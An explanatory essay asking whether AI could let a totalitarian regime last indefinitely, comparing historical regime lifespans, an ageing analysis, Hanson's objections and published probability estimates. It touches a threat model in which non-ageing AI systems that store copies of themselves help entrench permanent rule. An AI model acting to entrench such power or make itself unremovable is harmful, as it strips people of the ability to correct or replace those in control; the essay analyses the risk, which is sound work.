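Rulers who expected their regimes to last forever have a very poor record. China's First Emperor planned for his dynasty to last ten thousand generations, but rebels ended it about fifteen years after he unified the country. Hitler's Thousand-Year Reich lasted twelve years. 80,000 Hours' *Stable totalitarianism* concludes that no oppressive regime has lasted unchanged for much more than a century.

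Mortal people ran all of these regimes, while AI systems don't age and can store copies of themselves in many places. That is the usual reply to the historical record, but ageing may explain less of the record than this reply suggests. *AGI and Lock-in* cites an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg which found that the average dictator would have stayed in power only four years longer if nobody aged. The gain is small because a dictator who doesn't age can still lose power in other ways. For example, a dictator with an 8 per cent yearly chance of losing power and a 2 per cent chance of dying will rule for about ten years on average. Without the risk of death, he would rule for about twelve and a half.

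The economist Robin Hanson, quoted by a reader of Overcoming Bias, similarly objects that immortality alone is far from enough to produce stable values or a takeover. In Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he adds that even a power that dominated the Earth would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. This is a fair objection to the claim that a regime could last forever, but the competition would come too late to help anyone living under it.

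Past rulers needed officers and officials, so the historical record is a poor guide to how long a regime could last without them. It is much more informative about the years before AI has replaced them all. If a regime needed twenty years to automate its army, government and industry, and had a 5 per cent chance of falling each year, it would have only a 36 per cent chance of lasting that long. It would also have to overcome resistance from other countries.

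80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism over roughly the next century at below 1 per cent, using what it calls a highly simplified calculation. The calculation assumes that a dictator who tried to entrench his rule permanently would have a 5 per cent chance of success, even with the necessary technology. Caplan (Econlib, 2008) estimates a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. Spread evenly over ten centuries, that is about 0.5 per cent a century. Both figures are guesses. 80,000 Hours says its own is low partly because it expects the rest of the world to resist, so the risk would be higher if people took the low figure as a reason not to resist.
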